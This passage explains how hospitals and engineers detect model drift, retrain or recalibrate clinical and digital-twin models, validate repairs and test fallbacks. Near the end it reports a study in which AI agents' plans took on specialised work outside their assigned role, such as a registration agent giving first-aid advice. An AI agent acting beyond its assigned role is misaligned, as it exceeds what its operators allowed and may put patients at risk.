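With 250 outcomes, which typically included 19 to 27 attempts, refitting also made the ranking worse, lowering the AUC by 0.036 to 0.043. With 2,000 outcomes, intercept recalibration met the standard 92–100% of the time. In 2021 the original score already met it, and small updates mostly added noise. These numbers apply to one simple score based on students' self-reports, so they are not general minimums. Simple corrections probably also have an advantage in other cases where outcomes are scarce and the ranking is still good.

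Recalibration would not help the invented hospital, though, because the same 200 patients would still have the highest scores. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models for surgical patients from 2014 to 2023 and found a similar limit. Recalibrating the model for deaths twice and the one for pneumonia four times kept their calibration stable but did not restore their accuracy. Six recalibrations of the model for readmissions restored both calibration and accuracy.

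### How often to retrain

*Retraining* refits the model to newer cases, so it can capture patterns that recalibration cannot. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several retraining schedules for a model that predicts which children a hospital will admit. Without retraining, the AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and the average daily error in predicted beds rose from 2.73 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUC fell only to 0.838, and the bed error dropped from 2.47 to 1.78.

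Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining, with average AUCs of 0.844 and 0.843. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, an unchanged model averaged 0.875 over six years, compared with 0.893 for half-yearly retraining and 0.892 for quarterly retraining. Frequent retraining is also easier for admission prediction than for predictions made on a ward, because hospitals learn quickly whether they admitted a patient.

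Retraining a model when monitoring shows a need can work better than retraining on a fixed schedule. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study by Davis and colleagues of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, a monitored version needed one retraining and two recalibrations, and it was better calibrated than either the original model or one retrained every year.

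### How a useful warning spoils its training data

The admission models may hardly affect what they predict, but a deterioration warning is meant to prevent the predicted event, and doing so corrupts the records for the next round of training. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* gives the example of a doctor who recognises a high-risk patient and orders extra fluids, which prevent the injury. The training data then link a high-risk history to a good outcome. The paper assumes that such cases are too few to matter, but notes that testing the model on other records can't reveal the bias, because those records can contain the same misleading outcomes.

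In the earlier example, staff prevented half of the 40 deteriorations among the 200 patients with alarms, so the records showed a risk of 10% instead of 20%. Suppose all 200 patients have the same readings and an alarm sounds for any risk above 12%. A model retrained on last year's records predicts a 10% risk for these readings and raises no alarm, so nobody intervenes and all 40 patients deteriorate.

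Including older data in retraining reduces the problem. If the hospital trains on one year from before the model arrived and one year with it, the average is 15% and the alarms continue. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study of such feedback loops, which found that retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. In the example, however, using the full history only delays the failure. After five years with the model, the average is 11.7% and the alarms stop. Old records can also preserve patterns that no longer hold, and those patterns may be why the model needed retraining.

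The bias can also mislead people choosing between models. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) constructs an example in which the first model is crude, dividing patients into two groups and giving everyone in a group the same risk. Its replacement has exactly the right mathematical form but learns from patients whom staff treated on the first model's advice. As a result, the better model can appear worse.

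One remedy is to adjust the training data for the effects of treatment, much as Ansari and colleagues adjust a monitor's figures. They describe four situations of increasing difficulty. In the simplest, the treatment is introduced with the model, so nobody received it before. In the hardest, care also changes in other ways for patients who had no alarm, so even their outcomes no longer show what happens without extra treatment.

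A hospital could instead count every emergency treatment as a deterioration. This would restore the 20 prevented cases, but it would also count some false alarms as correct if staff had treated those patients. Hiding the alarms for a few randomly chosen patients would give cleaner training data, but it is as hard to justify here as for monitoring.

### Testing the repaired model

Developers usually try several repairs and keep the one with the best test score. That score is too optimistic, because they chose the repair partly for how well it happened to suit the test data. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, calls an update a *false improvement* if it looks better on the data used to choose it but is no better on separate data. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5–25.6% of the updates that developers would accept for any gain, however small, were false improvements. The share was 38–64% for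 gains of half a percentage point or less and 0–4% for gains above two points.

BRIDGE is a procedure for rejecting updates that only appear to improve a model. It divides the data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. It then resamples the results many times to estimate how uncertain the gain is, and accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a preset minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. On 12 clinical tasks, the share fell from 20% to zero. However, the procedure also rejects some small but real improvements. It relies on existing labels, so it does not protect against labels that treatment has altered.

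A better average can hide *regressions*, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If the old and repaired models each catch 40 of the same 50 patients, as many as ten of those whom the old model caught could now go unflagged. Nurses who had learned when to trust the old model could be caught out. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) addresses this by choosing the update with the highest value of

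β × AUC + (1 − β) × C

where C measures how many of the old model's correct rankings the new one keeps. A lower β gives more weight to consistency. After a failure, the comparison should be with the last healthy version, since there is little reason to preserve the degraded model's behaviour.

*Forgetting* is a regression on a whole group that has become rare in the training data. Suppose the hospital retrains only on patients who arrived after its neighbour closed, and the new model catches 80% of the once unfamiliar cases but only 50% of the familiar ones. With 45 once unfamiliar cases and 5 familiar ones a day, it catches about 38. If the neighbour reopens and the mix reverses, it catches about 26, fewer than the bedside rule. Keeping older cases in both the training data and the test data would reduce this risk.

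Small losses can also accumulate. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without any of them failing its test. The FDA therefore recommends comparing a modified model with both the previous version and the original.

### Shadow running and staged return

In *shadow running*, the repaired model scores live patients while staff see only the fallback's results. This can reveal faults that tests on stored records miss. For example, if a nurse enters an oxygen reading an hour late, the stored record includes it, but the live model scores the patient without it.

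The hospital should decide in advance what counts as a pass. In five days it has about 250 deteriorating patients, of whom a healthy model flags 200 (80%) on average. Suppose the model must flag at least 188 to pass. A healthy model would pass about 98% of the time, and one that flags only 70% of cases would pass about 4% of the time. If outcomes take two weeks to confirm, the result comes two weeks after the five days end.

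Staying on the rule for those five days leaves 50 patients worse off if the repair was sound. Returning the model to service immediately would leave 200 worse off if the repair had failed completely and nobody noticed for 20 days. Assuming that the shadow run always exposes a failed repair, waiting is better when the chance of failure is above 20%. If live monitoring would expose the failure within five days anyway, the threshold rises to 50%. A hospital that gets its outcomes quickly therefore has less need for a long shadow run.

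Comparing the shadow model directly with the rule can be misleading, because staff act only on the rule's alarms. Suppose the rule flags 30 of 50 deteriorations each day, or 60%, and staff prevent half of those 30. The record then contains 35 deteriorations, of which the rule flagged 15, or 43%. If the model's catches are unrelated to the rule's, the model still appears to flag 80%, its true rate. Its advantage therefore appears to be 37 percentage points instead of 20, so a fixed pass mark is safer than requiring the model to beat the rule.

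After a successful shadow run, the hospital can return the model to one ward first. If it has ten similar wards, a failed repair affects one patient a day there, compared with ten if the model returns to every ward at once. But a single ward has only five deteriorating patients a day and would need 50 days to provide 250 cases. Staged return is therefore better at exposing obvious problems, such as a flood of alarms, than at measuring how many patients the model catches. The hospital can measure that by keeping the model running in shadow on the other wards.

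Staff on the first ward also need to know what has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term *update opacity* for users' difficulty in understanding how an update has changed a system. A nurse who remembers that the old model was unreliable for patients on oxygen may continue to ignore alarms that are now correct. Opacity is likely to be worst with what the paper calls *continuous updating*, where monitoring constantly leads to further updates, because users have no single change to learn about.

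### US rules on planned updates

In the United States, a significant change to medical AI software generally requires a new submission to the FDA. A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get approval for specified updates in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can break the law.

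*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the three parts of a manufacturer's plan for updating a model. The first lists the changes. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the criteria for rolling it back. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer will usually need a new submission for any update that is not in the plan or cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria.

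One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the invented hospital's system. The maker of a patient monitor plans to retrain its model to reduce false alarms, and promises that sensitivity will stay within a stated margin of the original. The maker can release the retrained model if it meets both conditions. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan did not cover it.

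The comparison with the margin has to allow for chance. Suppose the original model catches 80% of cases and the plan permits a loss of three percentage points. A retrained model that catches 79% of 500 test cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 75.4% to 82.6%. The lower end is below 77%, so the model fails, although its measured sensitivity is only one point below the original's. The same result on 2,000 cases would pass, with a lower end of about 77.2%.

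A manufacturer has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the program correctly clears). It also could not do worse than the previous version by more than an allowed margin in subgroups of patients.

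Few manufacturers have taken up the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. The study did not establish why. One reason may be that a manufacturer has to foresee the repair. A plan to retrain on newer data would cover many gradual changes, but perhaps not a new disease that calls for a different kind of input. The hospital would then need its fallback for as long as the new submission took.

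Regulators elsewhere are taking a similar approach. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), recommends quantitative acceptance criteria and a mechanism to stop any change that does not meet them. Under the EU's AI Act, providers do not need a new assessment for changes they defined during the first one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year.

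## Digital twins that correct themselves

A hospital can take days to test a repaired model because staff can use the bedside rule in the meantime, but a machine that needs a new instruction many times a second cannot wait that long. Some engineers therefore design the machine's digital twin to detect errors and update itself while the machine runs. The twin then has to check its own repair, usually against only the machine's sensor readings.

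### Models, shadows and twins

Engineers use the term "digital twin" for quite different systems. In *Resilient Digital Twins* (2021), van der Aalst, Hinz and Weinhardt sort them by how information passes between the computer and reality.

| | How reality changes the model | How the model changes reality |
|---|---|---|
| Digital model | People build it by hand, and it stays the same until they edit it | People read the results and decide |
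| Digital shadow | Live data update it automatically | People read the results and decide |
| Digital twin | Live data update it automatically | Software acts on the results automatically |

A hand-built simulation of the invented hospital's emergency department would be a digital model. It would become a digital shadow if admissions data updated it, and a digital twin if it also moved staff between wards whenever it predicted a queue. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026) also requires data to pass both ways. By this standard, the hospital's warning system is at most a shadow, because a nurse decides what to do. Van der Aalst and his co-authors also reclassify some published "twins" for floods and earthquakes as digital models, since planners use them only to simulate scenarios. Others use the word more loosely. Flammini, for example, allows for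 twins that only advise people.

A shadow's error does harm only if a person acts on it, but a strict twin can act on its own error before anyone sees it.

### Who should recover the system

A digital twin built on data from normal times describes only those conditions. In March 2020, demand for masks and toilet paper jumped, governments restricted travel and work, and supply chains failed. Van der Aalst and colleagues argue that no amount of earlier data would have prepared a model for this. They reject two technical remedies. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, can adapt but is too slow. Transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned from one problem on another, works only if the two problems are similar enough.

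They argue that people can apply past experience to a situation that has no precedent. They therefore want people to compare and interpret the twin's answers, so that the two are resilient together even if the twin alone is not. They do not suggest switching the twin off in a crisis. Officials still needed data during the pandemic, and fairly simple statistical forecasts of infections helped them.

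The paper's view of common sense and creativity as human strengths has dated, because the gap between people and AI is much smaller now than in 2021. Its point about unrepresentative data has dated less, because it applies to any model that relies on past cases.

Flammini gives software a larger part. His design uses a loop from research on self-managing computers, called MAPE-K:

1. *Monitor.* Collect data from the system's sensors and programs.
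2. *Analyse.* Look for known faults and for any other departure from normal behaviour.
3. *Plan.* Try possible responses on the twin and choose the best.
4. *Execute.* Carry out the chosen response, such as restarting a program or switching to a spare part.

The K stands for knowledge that all four steps share, including past threats and the responses that worked. Flammini would place twins at several levels. If a program crashes in a self-driving car, a twin in the car can switch to a backup at once, even without an internet connection. A twin in a data centre reacts more slowly, but it can check whether similar cars have failed in the same way and help engineers plan a software patch.

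He describes the system's condition with four states.

| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Nominal | No known faults or anomalies |
| 2. Minor degradation | Little or no effect on performance, or on the ability to survive another small fault |
| 3. Major degradation | Clearly reduced performance or tolerance of further faults, but vital functions such as safety still work |
| 4. Compromised | Many small faults or one critical fault, so the system cannot safely continue without a prompt fix |

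Repairs can restore the system from any of the last three states. The fourth state is meant to be brief, but a hospital whose model has degraded unnoticed could stay in it for weeks, because the loop plans a repair only after monitoring detects a problem.

The two papers differ most over when a person should step in. In Flammini's design, software first looks for a fix by itself. If it finds none, it shuts the system down or hands over to another system, probably one that people control. He treats closer human supervision as an option where the law still requires it. Van der Aalst and colleagues want people involved in every disruption, because they do not expect software to recognise disruptions.

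Neither paper reports an experiment, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The chess players kept following bad suggestions, but the Michigan nurses noticed that something was wrong with their sepsis alerts. Lam and colleagues add that heavy reliance on automation can make operators less aware of what is happening, while too much manual intervention slows the response.

Part of the disagreement is about timescale. Flammini mostly has devices and vehicles in mind, where a fault may need a response within a second. Van der Aalst and colleagues write about twins of whole organisations, where a disruption lasts for weeks and managers have time to think. It seems reasonable to leave fast, familiar faults to software and slow, unfamiliar ones to people. Faults that are both fast and unfamiliar are harder, and neither design handles them convincingly.

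### A resilient plant and a resilient twin

Writers on this subject often merge the claim that a twin can make a plant more resilient, for example by predicting breakdowns, with the claim that the twin itself must be resilient. *Resilient cognitive twin* (Ge and Qin, 2025) explains why the first depends on the second. Connecting a twin closely to a plant makes the whole system more complex and means that a failure in one can spread to the other.

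Suppose that the invented hospital's heating plant works 99% of the time, and that a twin which predicts breakdowns would halve its downtime. The twin also works 99% of the time, and it fails independently of the plant. If the plant can run without the twin, heating is available for

0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 99.5%

of the time. If the plant stops whenever the twin does, the figure is

0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 98.5%

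The hospital would then have no heating for about 131 hours a year, compared with 88 before it bought the twin. The twin prevents breakdowns equally well in both cases. With the closer connection, the hospital would benefit only if the twin worked more than 99.5% of the time. Lam and colleagues report that many twins have no redundancy and no way to switch to a backup.

Ge and Qin's remedy is to build the twin from loosely connected parts, spread between local devices and central computers, so that software can recombine the parts as conditions change. They validated the approach on a twin for urban floods. Under the *urban flooding digital twin system framework*, such a twin must prepare what-if scenarios, test readiness, coordinate response services, and forecast risks during the recovery. An earlier prototype, *A Generative City Digital Twin System for Flooding Emergency Management*, automatically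 builds a twin for whichever area the user selects. This could help in a disruption, because a new twin of the flooded district need not reuse every assumption of an old one.

*A Self-Healing and Fault-Tolerant Cloud-based Digital Twin Processing Management Model* (Saxena and Singh, 2025) describes software that helps keep a digital twin running. The software predicts which of the twin's computing tasks are likely to run short of capacity and runs several copies of those tasks. On recorded workloads, it improved availability by up to 13.2%. This doesn't ensure that the twin is accurate, because if all the copies receive the same faulty reading, they will probably all produce a bad prediction.

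In *An intelligent agent-based architecture for resilient digital twins in manufacturing*, Vrabič, Erkoyuncu and colleagues (2021) built a digital twin from agents, which are programs that work partly independently. The agents detect disruptions and adapt the twin so that it still matches the real process. The researchers demonstrated the twin on a manufacturing process at very low temperatures. They treat how accurately a twin represents the process as part of its robustness, and how promptly it updates as part of its resilience. Accuracy and promptness can conflict, because a prompt update has to rely on very little new data.

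### A metal printer that updates its own model

In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) automated every step from detecting a problem to returning the repaired model to service. Their main example is a 3D printer that melts metal with a laser as it deposits it. If the pool of molten metal has the wrong depth, the finished part can contain pores. The twin predicts the pool's temperature and depth for the next 50 time steps, or just under two seconds, and a controller uses the predictions to set the laser's power. All the results come from simulation, with a physics program standing in for the printer.

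The controller plans the laser's power for all 50 steps, applies only the first step, and then makes a new plan from the latest measurements. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. To leave a safety margin, the twin predicts a range as well as a middle value. The true depth should fall below the top of the range 95% of the time, and the controller keeps the top of the range under the depth limit. If the limit is 30%, the middle prediction is 25% and the top of the range is 29%, the plan is acceptable. If the prediction becomes less certain and the top rises to 32%, the controller has to choose another plan, even though the middle prediction is still 25%.

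This caution depends on the range being right, and a change in the metal can make it wrong. To detect such a change, the software calculates a *gradient* after each measurement, which describes how small changes to some of the network's settings would have altered the prediction error. While the model is healthy, the gradients vary around a stable average. If the process changes, they start to lean in one direction, because the same adjustment would improve one prediction after another. With sₜ for the gradient at time t, the software keeps a running average

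zₜ = λsₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

and measures how far it is from the healthy average s̄:

T² = (zₜ − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (zₜ − s̄)

Here Σ describes how much the gradients normally vary. The software raises an alarm when T² passes a limit that the healthy process should exceed only about once in 10,000 measurements.

A simplified case with a single setting shows why averaging helps. Suppose healthy gradients are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.02, the value Chen and colleagues used for the printer, the running average has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A change that shifts every gradient by 0.5 would be hard to see in one measurement. After about 80 measurements, or three seconds, it would move the running average to 0.4, four standard deviations above its healthy mean.

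After an alarm, the existing model keeps running while the software collects 300 new measurements and trains a copy on them. It leaves the copy's original 796,594 settings alone and trains 7,476 additional ones. This technique, *low-rank adaptation* or LoRA, is common with language models. If a matrix W holds the settings of one layer of the network, the updated layer is

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much smaller matrices. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 settings in W, but B and A can have as few as 100 each. Three hundred noisy measurements are more likely to be enough for a small correction than for a whole new network, and the original settings preserve what the network learned earlier.

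The software then tests the copy on another 50 measurements and switches to it only if its average error is lower than the current model's at the 5% significance level. The test resamples the results in blocks of three to allow for errors that persist from one measurement to the next, but these blocks may be too short. Consecutive 50-step forecasts share 49 steps, so their errors are probably correlated over many more than three measurements. If so, a poor update would pass more often than the 5% level suggests.

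If the copy fails, the software gathers more data and tries again. After three failures in a row, it can stop the machine and call a person. This is close to Flammini's sequence, with a fixed limit on consecutive failures.

### What the simulated printer achieved

From time step 2,000, the researchers gradually replaced 7.3% of the simulated stainless steel with another steel. In a run without depth limits, the software detected the change after 239 steps, shortly before the temperature visibly left its target. With depth limits, it took about 300 steps. The table compares the full method with two alternatives.

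| | Never update | Update at every step | Detect, update and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature error, no depth limits | 56.5 K | 43.3 K | 34.7 K |
| Time steps above the upper depth limit | 46% | 18% | 15.5% |

The full method did best on both measures, but only slightly better than constant updating on the second. The controller was designed to stay within the depth limit at least 95% of the time, but with the full method it still violated the limit 15.5% of the time, about three times the rate the design allows. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods fully restored the intended performance.

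Much of the remaining error comes from delay. After an alarm, the software needs 350 measurements to train and test a copy, which takes more than 12 seconds, and the old model controls the laser throughout. Because updating at every step avoids this delay, it generally gave lower errors over the whole run in a simpler simulated system, where the researchers could repeat the experiment 30 times. Flammini makes a related point about safety standards that require full validation of every update, arguing that going without an update can do more harm than making one whose effects are not fully predictable. In the printer, however, constant updating made the temperature overshoot at the start of new layers, even before the metal had changed.

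The software also cannot raise an alarm for about 25 seconds after each update, because it needs 700 measurements to learn which gradients are normal for the new model. The researchers assume that a second large change will not closely follow the first, which is plausible for slow wear but less so for a machine that is breaking down.

How the software updates the model also affects whether it can detect the next change. In the simpler system, the version with LoRA detected both changes in all 30 runs and raised false alarms in three. A version that retrained the whole network missed the second change in nine runs, and one that retrained only the last layer raised false alarms in 23 runs. The final test made little difference to accuracy, but without it, the version that retrained the whole network in some cases broke its limits far more often.

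In the run without depth limits, the printer's software raised another alarm at step 4,871, although the metal had not changed again. The first update had used data from lower layers, and the nozzle had since risen as the part grew. The alarm prompted another update, which was useful here. But the detector cannot tell a changed process from unfamiliar inputs, so its alarms do not show what has happened to the machine.

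A real printer would be harder to control than the simulated one, which models heat conduction but not melting or the flow of liquid metal. The researchers also assume that sensors can measure the pool's temperature and depth. They tested a change of metal but not a faulty sensor.

### A changed machine or a faulty sensor

When a twin's prediction and a sensor's reading disagree, the machine may have changed, the sensor may be faulty or the twin may have been wrong from the start. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) points out that engineers use the same comparison both to find faults in a machine, assuming that the model is right, and to check the model, assuming that the machine is working properly.

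*Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026) takes the first approach with a physical test rig. For each quantity, the software calculates

ε = |measured value − simulated value|

and treats a result above a set threshold as a sign that a component has changed. The threshold allows for random noise and small modelling errors. A sensor that consistently reads too high would also exceed it, and engineers might then replace a sound component.

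A second, independent check can narrow down the cause. Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026), in *BALLAST*, use one to protect a twin of a water-treatment test plant. Beside the learned twin, they run a calculation based on the fact that water does not appear or vanish. For a tank that holds a volume V,

r = |dV/dt − inflow + outflow|

should be close to zero. In normal operation, 2.5 cubic metres an hour flow in and 1.8 flow out, so the volume should rise by 0.7. If the level sensor shows a rise of only 0.2, r is 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.35. According to the paper, the combination stayed stable when the researchers simulated sensor drift.

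The calculation shows that something is wrong but not what. If engineers added a second level sensor and an inlet flow meter, four possible causes would each produce a different pattern, provided that only one thing had gone wrong.

| Cause | Do the level sensors agree? | Does the flow meter match the expected inflow? | Does the first level sensor match the measured flows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Yes | Yes | No |
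| Partly blocked inlet | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faulty first level sensor | No | Yes | No |
| Faulty flow meter | Yes | No | No |

An attacker can defeat such checks by altering several readings so that they remain consistent with one another. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) cites earlier work on such false data. The study is a simulation in which a model estimates the probability of each cause, and the operator chooses a response according to its cost. For example, if updating a twin from a faulty sensor costs ten times as much as sending a technician, the software should update the twin without an inspection only when the probability of a sensor fault is below 10%.

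*AgenticTwin* (2026) connects a language model to a digital twin so that users can ask about an anomaly, which may help operators investigate it. The paper also warns that detectors relying entirely on sensor data may become less reliable when that data is corrupt, and a clear explanation from a language model would not fix this.

Some sensor errors do little harm. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) simulated a building whose sensors drifted or lost data. The errors changed the controller's decisions, but overall conditions in the building stayed close to those a controller with perfect information would have achieved. Adding data-cleaning software sometimes moved decisions further from those of the perfect-information controller without improving the results. The building used simple threshold control, so the finding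 may not apply to a metal printer, where a brief error can leave a permanent flaw.

### When a twin learns from a fault

The risk is greater when the twin updates itself. Suppose the printer's temperature sensor starts to read 50 K too low. The controller raises the laser's power until the reading looks right, which makes the metal 50 K too hot. At first, the only sign of trouble is that the twin's predictions disagree with the sensor.

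The software then trains a copy of the model on the faulty readings. The copy predicts the next 50 readings better than the old model does because they come from the same sensor, so it could well pass the test and replace the old model. The software would then use more faulty readings to decide what counts as normal, and the alarm would stop while the metal was still too hot. Chen and colleagues did not test this case, so nobody knows how often their safeguards would prevent it.

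The damage would last for a while after the sensors were repaired. If the invented hospital's oxygen sensors read three points low, a patient at 95% would show 92%, and a model retrained on such readings would treat 92% as harmless. After the hospital replaced the sensors, the model could give a low score to a patient whose oxygen had really fallen to 92%.

The water-balance calculation avoids this problem because it is not trained on data. A fault that corrupts the twin's training data does not change the rule that water in minus water out equals the change in volume. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues assume that an attacker may corrupt up to 10% of the records used to retrain the twin, which is one reason they keep the calculation separate.

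A fixed check can still miss slow drift, because it has to tolerate some error. A level sensor that drifted by 0.3 cubic metres an hour would stay under the limit of 0.35, but after a day its reading would be wrong by 7.2 cubic metres. Measuring the tank by hand once a day would reveal the error, unless the twin had already used the sensor's readings to update itself.

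## Preparing for failure through tests, practice and legal duties

A monitor, a fallback and a repair plan can each look sound and still fail the first time a hospital needs all three. The hospital can find the weak points earlier by deliberately causing failures when staff are ready and no patient's care depends on the outcome.

### Injecting faults

*Fault injection* means deliberately introducing a fault to see how a system and its users respond. The invented hospital could run a copy of its warning system on live data, corrupt the data before it reaches the copy, and hide the copy's scores from nurses. The table lists five faults worth trying.

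| Fault | How to create it | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Delete a fifth of the oxygen readings | A check for blanks before the model scores a patient |
| Stale data | Keep resending each patient's last readings with a new time stamp | A check for readings that never change |
| Plausible but wrong data | Lower every oxygen reading by three points | A nurse's own measurement |
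| Lost supplier | Block the connection to the model's server | Software that counts failed requests |
| Degraded model | Swap in a version that catches fewer patients | A check of recent outcomes |

Plausible but wrong data is probably the hardest to detect, because each reading looks believable on its own.

Researchers can test people in the same way. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and secretly switched off the instrument-failure warnings. They made the pilot's own heading indicator wrong, then the pilot's altimeter, but left the other heading indicators and altimeters working, so a pilot could find the fault by comparing them. In a third test, they made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong in a consistent way, so comparing the readings would not help. A hospital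 needs both kinds of test, because two screens showing the same corrupted record will match.

Each test should measure the time from the fault to the alarm, from the alarm until every ward is using the bedside rule, and from then until a healthy model is back in service. Suppose the results are 3 days, 12 hours and 8 days. At 20 extra misses a day on the degraded model and 10 on the rule, an incident like this would add

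3 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 + 8 × 10 = 150

missed patients. Detecting the fault a day sooner would avoid 20 of these misses and repairing the model a day faster would avoid 10, but halving the switching time would avoid only 5.

The hospital can measure how long a monitor would take to detect bad predictions by running it on stored records, since it can process a month of data in minutes. Switching to the fallback depends on people, so timing it requires an unannounced exercise, preferably one that includes a night shift.

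A few successful tests are weak evidence that the monitor is reliable. If it catches all n injected faults of one kind, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true detection rate for such faults is at least 0.05^(1/n). This lower bound is 74% when n is 10, and it doesn't reach 95% until n is 59.

### Which combinations of faults a system survives

Faults can also occur together. Ten kinds of fault, each absent, moderate or severe, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which is too many to test one by one. Matei and Zhenirovskyy (2026), in *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience*, describe a way to test some combinations and predict the rest. They give each fault a severity from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete) and define the *resilience capacity* as

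C = {all combinations of severities at which the system still meets every requirement}

Its size, as a share of all possible combinations, is a measure of resilience.

Suppose the invented hospital requires the model to catch at least 25 patients a day. If a is the share of oxygen readings that are missing and b is the share of blood tests that are missing, the model catches 40 − 20a − 10b patients a day. The hospital can lose 60% of the oxygen readings (28 patients caught) or all of the blood tests (30 caught), but not both at once (18 caught). The model meets the requirement when a ≤ 0.75 − 0.5b. This is true for half of all combinations of a and b, so the capacity is 0.5.

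A real system has no such formula, so the method has to find the boundary by testing:

1. Test a few combinations and record whether the system meets its requirements.
2. Extend each result. If a combination passes, every milder one passes too, and if it fails, every more severe one fails. In the example, a pass at a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 settles 24% of all combinations, and a failure at a = 0.7 and b = 0.5 settles another 15%.
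3. Train a classifier on the results to predict the remaining combinations.
4. Test the combination that the classifier is least sure about, which is usually near the boundary, and retrain. Repeat until the test budget runs out.

Matei and Zhenirovskyy tried this on a simulated factory with about 110 machines and 40 types of part. The faults were machine slowdowns, and the factory had to fill the week's orders despite them. After 1,281 tests, the classifier correctly classified 82% of about 10,000 new combinations, compared with 50% for a simpler method based on random sampling. After 2,561 tests, the figures were 90% and 71%. Each test used a simplified calculation that can count a schedule as feasible even if the machines could not carry it out, so the factory's true capacity may be smaller than the method suggests.

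The second step is risky for AI advice, because a larger fault can do less harm than a smaller one. If the invented hospital lost 80% of its oxygen readings, the model would keep running and catch 24 patients, below the requirement. If it lost all of them, the software might shut the model down, and staff would switch to the rule and catch 30. A hospital that tested only the complete loss would wrongly conclude that it could survive the partial one. The capacity also gives every combination equal weight, so a value of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of surviving the next incident.

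### AI agents under accumulating difficulties

New problems can also arrive before anyone has solved the earlier ones. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) tested how AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, plan under such conditions. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 twelve simulated healthcare tasks, such as registering emergency patients and monitoring people in a sleep clinic overnight, and ran each task five times with each model. Each of the 120 runs went through light, medium and heavy rounds of difficulty. Every round added a technical problem, a problem with the person the agent was helping, and an organisational problem such as a staff shortage. The table shows how many of the 120 action plans had each feature.

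| Feature of the plan | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on some human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| Needs a person to complete the core task | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| States a limit on what the agent can do | 8 | 19 | 34 |

Although handing over to a person may well be the right decision, the agents depended on staff most in the heavy round, when fewer people and other resources were available. Every plan in that round involved human support, but many of the requests were vague, and only 62 plans directed a concrete request to an identifiable role or team.

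In 49 of the heavy-round plans, the agent took on specialised work outside its assigned role. In an earlier round, an agent meant to register patients gave first-aid instructions to someone with a bleeding hand. The researchers did not judge whether such steps were appropriate. They also studied only written plans, which nobody carried out, so the results show how the agents intended to cope but not whether patients would have been safe.

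### Staffing the manual fallback

Plans that hand work to people assume that somebody is free to do it. Shelby argues that a documented fallback without resources is not a control. He counts human oversight as protection only if the manual route has staff who can still do the work without AI and who practise it often enough.

In the invented hospital, the bedside rule improves on the degraded model only if enough nurses are free to apply it. If a nurse needs three minutes to score one patient, scoring 1,000 patients takes 50 hours, or just over six eight-hour shifts. If the hospital can free only four nurses for one shift each, they will reach 640 patients and catch about 19 of the 50 who deteriorate, whereas the degraded model would catch 20 if left on.

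Skill matters as much as time. If nurses reach a share r of patients and score a share k of those correctly, and if every wrong score means a missed case, they catch

30 × r × k

patients a day. Reaching 85% of patients and scoring 75% of them correctly might seem good enough for an emergency, but it also gives only about 19 catches. The rule beats the degraded model only when r × k is above two-thirds.

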